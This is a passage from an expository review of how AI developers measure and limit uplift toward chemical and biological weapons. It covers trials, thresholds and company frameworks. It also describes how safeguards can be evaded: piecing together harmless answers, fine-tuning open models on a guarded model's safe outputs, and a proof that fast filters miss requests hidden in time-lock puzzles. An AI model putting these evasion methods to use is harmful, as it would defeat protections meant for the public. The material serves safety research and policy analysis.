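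As a model improves, $\Delta_i$ shrinks and $R$ must approach $R^*$, which may be high if the training data contains the pieces of a dangerous method. But the bound is too loose to explain the experiment. With a difference of 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 200 tokens has $\Delta_i=2$. For five such answers, the right-hand side is about 2.2, which is no constraint because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

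As a defence, Liao and colleagues trained a small model to search past requests for those that might serve the same hidden goal. A second model then judges the new request together with the ones the first model found. On reworded questions, one version detected 50 per cent of harmful requests when given one earlier request and 77 per cent when given five. About 9 per cent of its warnings were false, in a test where harmful requests were far more common than in real traffic.

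Finding related requests is harder in a large collection. The researchers mixed their questions with 50,000 real requests and added further requests with similar wording but different goals. For harmful goals, the top search result was a related request only 51 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the search model.

The company would also have to keep and search its users' private conversations, and could mistake a user's unrelated questions for parts of a plot. An attacker could avoid the search by using several accounts or several companies' models. Under the simulator-based definition, the observer's view would then include more answers than any single company can see.

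### Training another model on harmless answers

An observer can also train their own model on harmless answers. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, using open models that no longer refused requests. They trained each one on a guarded commercial model's harmless answers about a related scientific field, then tested it on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

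They measured how much of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted commercial model the training closed. If $m$ is a model's score, this share is

$$\frac{m(\text{trained open model})-m(\text{original open model})}{m(\text{unrestricted model})-m(\text{original open model})}.$$

Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 38.8 per cent of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1 per cent of the same gap for Llama 3.3 70B. In another test, answers from a model behind an early version of Anthropic's classifiers closed 49.0 per cent.

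As controls, the researchers trained the open models on the models' own answers or on chemistry textbooks. The models gained little or got worse, so neither extra training nor basic public chemistry explains the effect.

In a direct comparison, the safeguards reduced the gain by about a third. Training on harmful answers closed 50.9 per cent of the gap, and training on harmless ones closed 33.7 per cent. But switching to a newer commercial model increased the gain by more than the safeguards reduced it.

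Another language model scored these results, and nobody tried the procedures in a laboratory. The scoring model's preferences matched those of human experts 88 per cent of the time in a small study. However, it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers planted in good answers, and a single mistake can ruin a chemical procedure. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the open models improved than evidence of what a person could make with their help.

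A filter that judges each answer separately has no reason to block this training data. A simulator-based definition might permit it too, because a reference model with no knowledge of chemical weapons could still be excellent at chemistry, and training an open model on its harmless answers might help that model just as much. Nobody has tested this. If it did help, the company could prevent the gain only by withholding general skill in chemistry, which would make the model less useful to every chemist. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that companies could instead restrict advanced scientific help to users whose identity they have checked.

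### Theoretical limits of filters

A filter may be unable to detect even a request that is harmful on its own. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this for some models under a cryptographic assumption. Shafi Goldwasser, one of its co-authors, helped invent semantic security and zero-knowledge proofs.

The main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a long computation. An attacker seals a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides it in a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's prompt from an innocent one.

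The theorem needs several conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter must be much faster than the model and must work without full access to the model's weights.
- There must be many different innocent prompts, because otherwise the attacker could not hide a message among them.

The theorem also shows only that such a model exists, not that every model is vulnerable. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, since it is built to look for hidden puzzles and act on them, but add that weaknesses that once seemed artificial later led to real attacks on cryptographic systems.

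The theorem does not apply if a company uses a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the company would then have to make sure the filter was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. A filter only has to recognise harm, so it may be easier to make safe than the model, which would weaken this objection. But Ball and colleagues also prove that filters for answers can fail even with more computing time than the model. That proof uses an artificial standard of harm, under which no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones.

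Anthropic's linear probe does not meet the main theorem's conditions because it reads the guarded model's activations. If the model opened a hidden puzzle, the probe might detect the harmful request in those activations without opening the puzzle itself. The probe would help much less against inference, where the user may reach the harmful conclusion without the model representing it.

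## Human trials against an internet-only baseline

Developers can also test what a model's answers add up to by giving the model to people and seeing what they achieve. In an uplift trial, one group works on a task with the model and the internet, and another works with the internet alone. The internet-only group stands in for the simulator, and its permitted knowledge is whatever a person can find with a search engine. If $p_M$ and $p_I$ are the two groups' chances of success, the trial estimates

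$$p_M-p_I .$$

This is the advantage, averaged over participants, of a single test that checks whether the person succeeded. As in Cohen's clean-room definition for copyright, the comparison is between what people produce, not the texts they read.

A positive result doesn't show that the model revealed anything hazardous, because ordinary teaching of laboratory technique also counts as uplift in a comparison with the internet.

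### The companies' thresholds

AI companies use uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The table compares the biological thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Framework | What the model can do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | None named |
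| Anthropic, new weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | "the best AI models as of 2023" |
| Google | give "low to medium resourced actors uplift", adding expected harm on a severe scale | "a baseline without generative AI" |
| OpenAI | give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "tools available in 2021" |

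Anthropic's baseline for new weapons therefore includes the chatbots of 2023, while Google's excludes chatbots and OpenAI's dates from the year before ChatGPT was released. None of the thresholds specifies how large an increase must be to count as significant or meaningful. In a safety report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind called its estimates of the harm from such help "highly uncertain".

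OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws, repeats the 2021 baseline for its second tier of risk. Its first tier covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines. A model can fit both descriptions because search engines now include AI. It might add little to a current search engine and still help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 could.

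OpenAI's wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Attack plans on paper

Researchers can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so in many trials participants write a plan, which experts then score. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews early trials of this kind. In a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). But a study with 15 teams could have detected only a very large difference, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

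Anthropic found uplift in its own 2025 trial of its Claude 4 models. Gupta and colleagues report the increase as 2.53-fold with Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with the smaller Sonnet 4.

Their own trial, at Amazon, was much larger, with 527 participants who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those in the biological part had taken at least one college course in the life sciences but had not finished a degree in them. One group planned with a search engine, then revised their plans on a second day with an unreleased model. Another had only the search engine, and a third used the model from the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

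The researchers declared material uplift only if the model improved both new and revised plans, and each improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, a repeat of the test no longer showed material uplift. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas, although experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 19 per cent of the assisted biological plans.

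This rule can miss increases that matter. By the lowest of the expert ratings, the assisted biological plans had an average 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties. Even a rise from zero to 2.6 per cent would fall short of the ten percentage points that the rule requires, so the rule would also miss a roughly fivefold rise from 0.5 per cent. A fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$ causes the same problem for passwords. The experts also scored accuracy and completeness, which had more room to rise, but those scores did not reach the threshold in biology either.

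The rule also differs from a simulator-based definition in requiring both comparisons to show uplift, whereas a model would fail the definition if either did. However, there was reason to be cautious about the revised plans. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

### Novices in a laboratory

A good plan doesn't help someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people attempted a common but complex procedure using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The study had too few participants to give a statistically significant result.

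*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. The researchers gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

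The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. For the second group, the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The instructions stated only the goals. Participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

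The table gives the percentage who succeeded. Regular attenders are, with few exceptions, those who came to at least 35 sessions.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 | 0.759 |
| Cell growing, all participants | 68.8 | 55.3 | 0.059 |
| Cell growing, regular attenders | 79.7 | 62.5 | 0.025 |

Four people succeeded with models and five without. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

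Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked in the last four tasks, counting each step separately. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

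### Why the results differ

The effect was far larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that required no laboratory work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted.

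The tasks probably explain more of the gap than participants' general skill does, since both studies used novices. In the laboratory trial, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text can only describe.

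Manual skill can't be the whole explanation, because the Amazon trial required none and still found no material uplift in biology. Writing a complete attack plan also differs from answering a question with one right answer, because a single bad step can spoil the plan. The trials also reported their results differently. An increase in score from 4 to 10 per cent of the scale is 2.5-fold, about the size Anthropic reported for Opus 4, but it is only six percentage points, too small to count under Amazon's rule.

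The gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 suggests that the choice of model matters too. Most of the laboratory trial took place before GPT-5 was released, and participants had access to it only in the trial's last weeks. Current models are much more capable, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. No trial has repeated the same laboratory tasks with newer models and similar novices, so nobody knows how far the null result applies to those models.

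### From an average to every observer

A simulator-based definition covers every observer and every test of the outcome, whereas a trial estimates an average for one task. Clear uplift in a trial can therefore show that a model offers help beyond what the internet provides, but a null result can't rule this out.

Suppose a model enables one person in a hundred to complete a procedure they would otherwise have failed, and makes no difference to anyone else. If 6.6 per cent succeed without the model, as in the laboratory trial, 7.6 per cent would succeed with it. A trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. But the one person the model helps may be the one who matters, if they are also unusually determined.

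A null result may also reflect how people used the model. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help the model diagnose a failed experiment. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so more effort alone may not help. A person skilled at questioning models might still get more from them. OpenAI treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

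It is hard to keep even the internet-only group free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, notes that search engines now contain AI features, that websites publish AI-written text, and that participants can use chatbots at home. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasional use of AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Blocking chatbots doesn't remove AI-written pages. If those pages help the control group, a trial today will underestimate uplift over the tools of 2021, and researchers can't check this directly because they can't recreate the internet of 2021.

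### Counting other companies' models

The baseline moves much further if it includes other companies' current models. Suppose 2 per cent of novices could complete a dangerous task with a search engine. A developer releases a model that raises this to 3 per cent, and a rival's next model raises it to 4. Each company compares its model with the best one already available and finds an increase of only one percentage point. After ten such releases, 12 per cent of novices can complete the task, although no company has exceeded a limit of one point.

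Small increases add up over releases, just as small leaks add up over many answers. With a fixed baseline, the one-point limit would apply to the total increase, however many models were released.

The argument for counting other models is about marginal risk, which is how much one more release adds to the existing risk. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a company that restricts its own model inconveniences vaccine researchers and hardly hinders an attacker. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. The current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

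All three frameworks allow some reasoning of this kind, with different restrictions:

- Google may consider other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it treats the added risk as probably low.
- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.
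- Anthropic must publish a comparison with its competitors if it relies on marginal risk while the risk from the whole industry is high. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

OpenAI's third condition slows the ratchet but doesn't stop it, because a company can lower its standards and still be slightly more careful than a rival whose standards keep falling. The first condition could stop it, but only if "overall risk" means the total since a fixed date. If it means the risk since the rival's release, each step will again look small.

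One argument for a fixed baseline is that the public faces the total risk, whichever company added the last part. A fixed baseline also stops two companies with equally dangerous models from each citing the other's model to claim that its own adds no risk. The other model may also not stay available, since a company can add filters to a hosted model or withdraw it, although nobody can recall downloaded weights. Marginal risk is therefore a weak argument when the other model's owner could soon fix it, and a stronger one when the model is downloadable.

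A company can use both baselines if it keeps their purposes separate. It can use the fixed one to measure how dangerous a model is, and the moving one to help decide whether a particular safeguard would still prevent any harm. Google's framework comes close to this because it defines its threshold against a world without generative AI and considers other models only when deciding whether to accept the risk. But it doesn't limit how far the total risk may rise through a series of such decisions.
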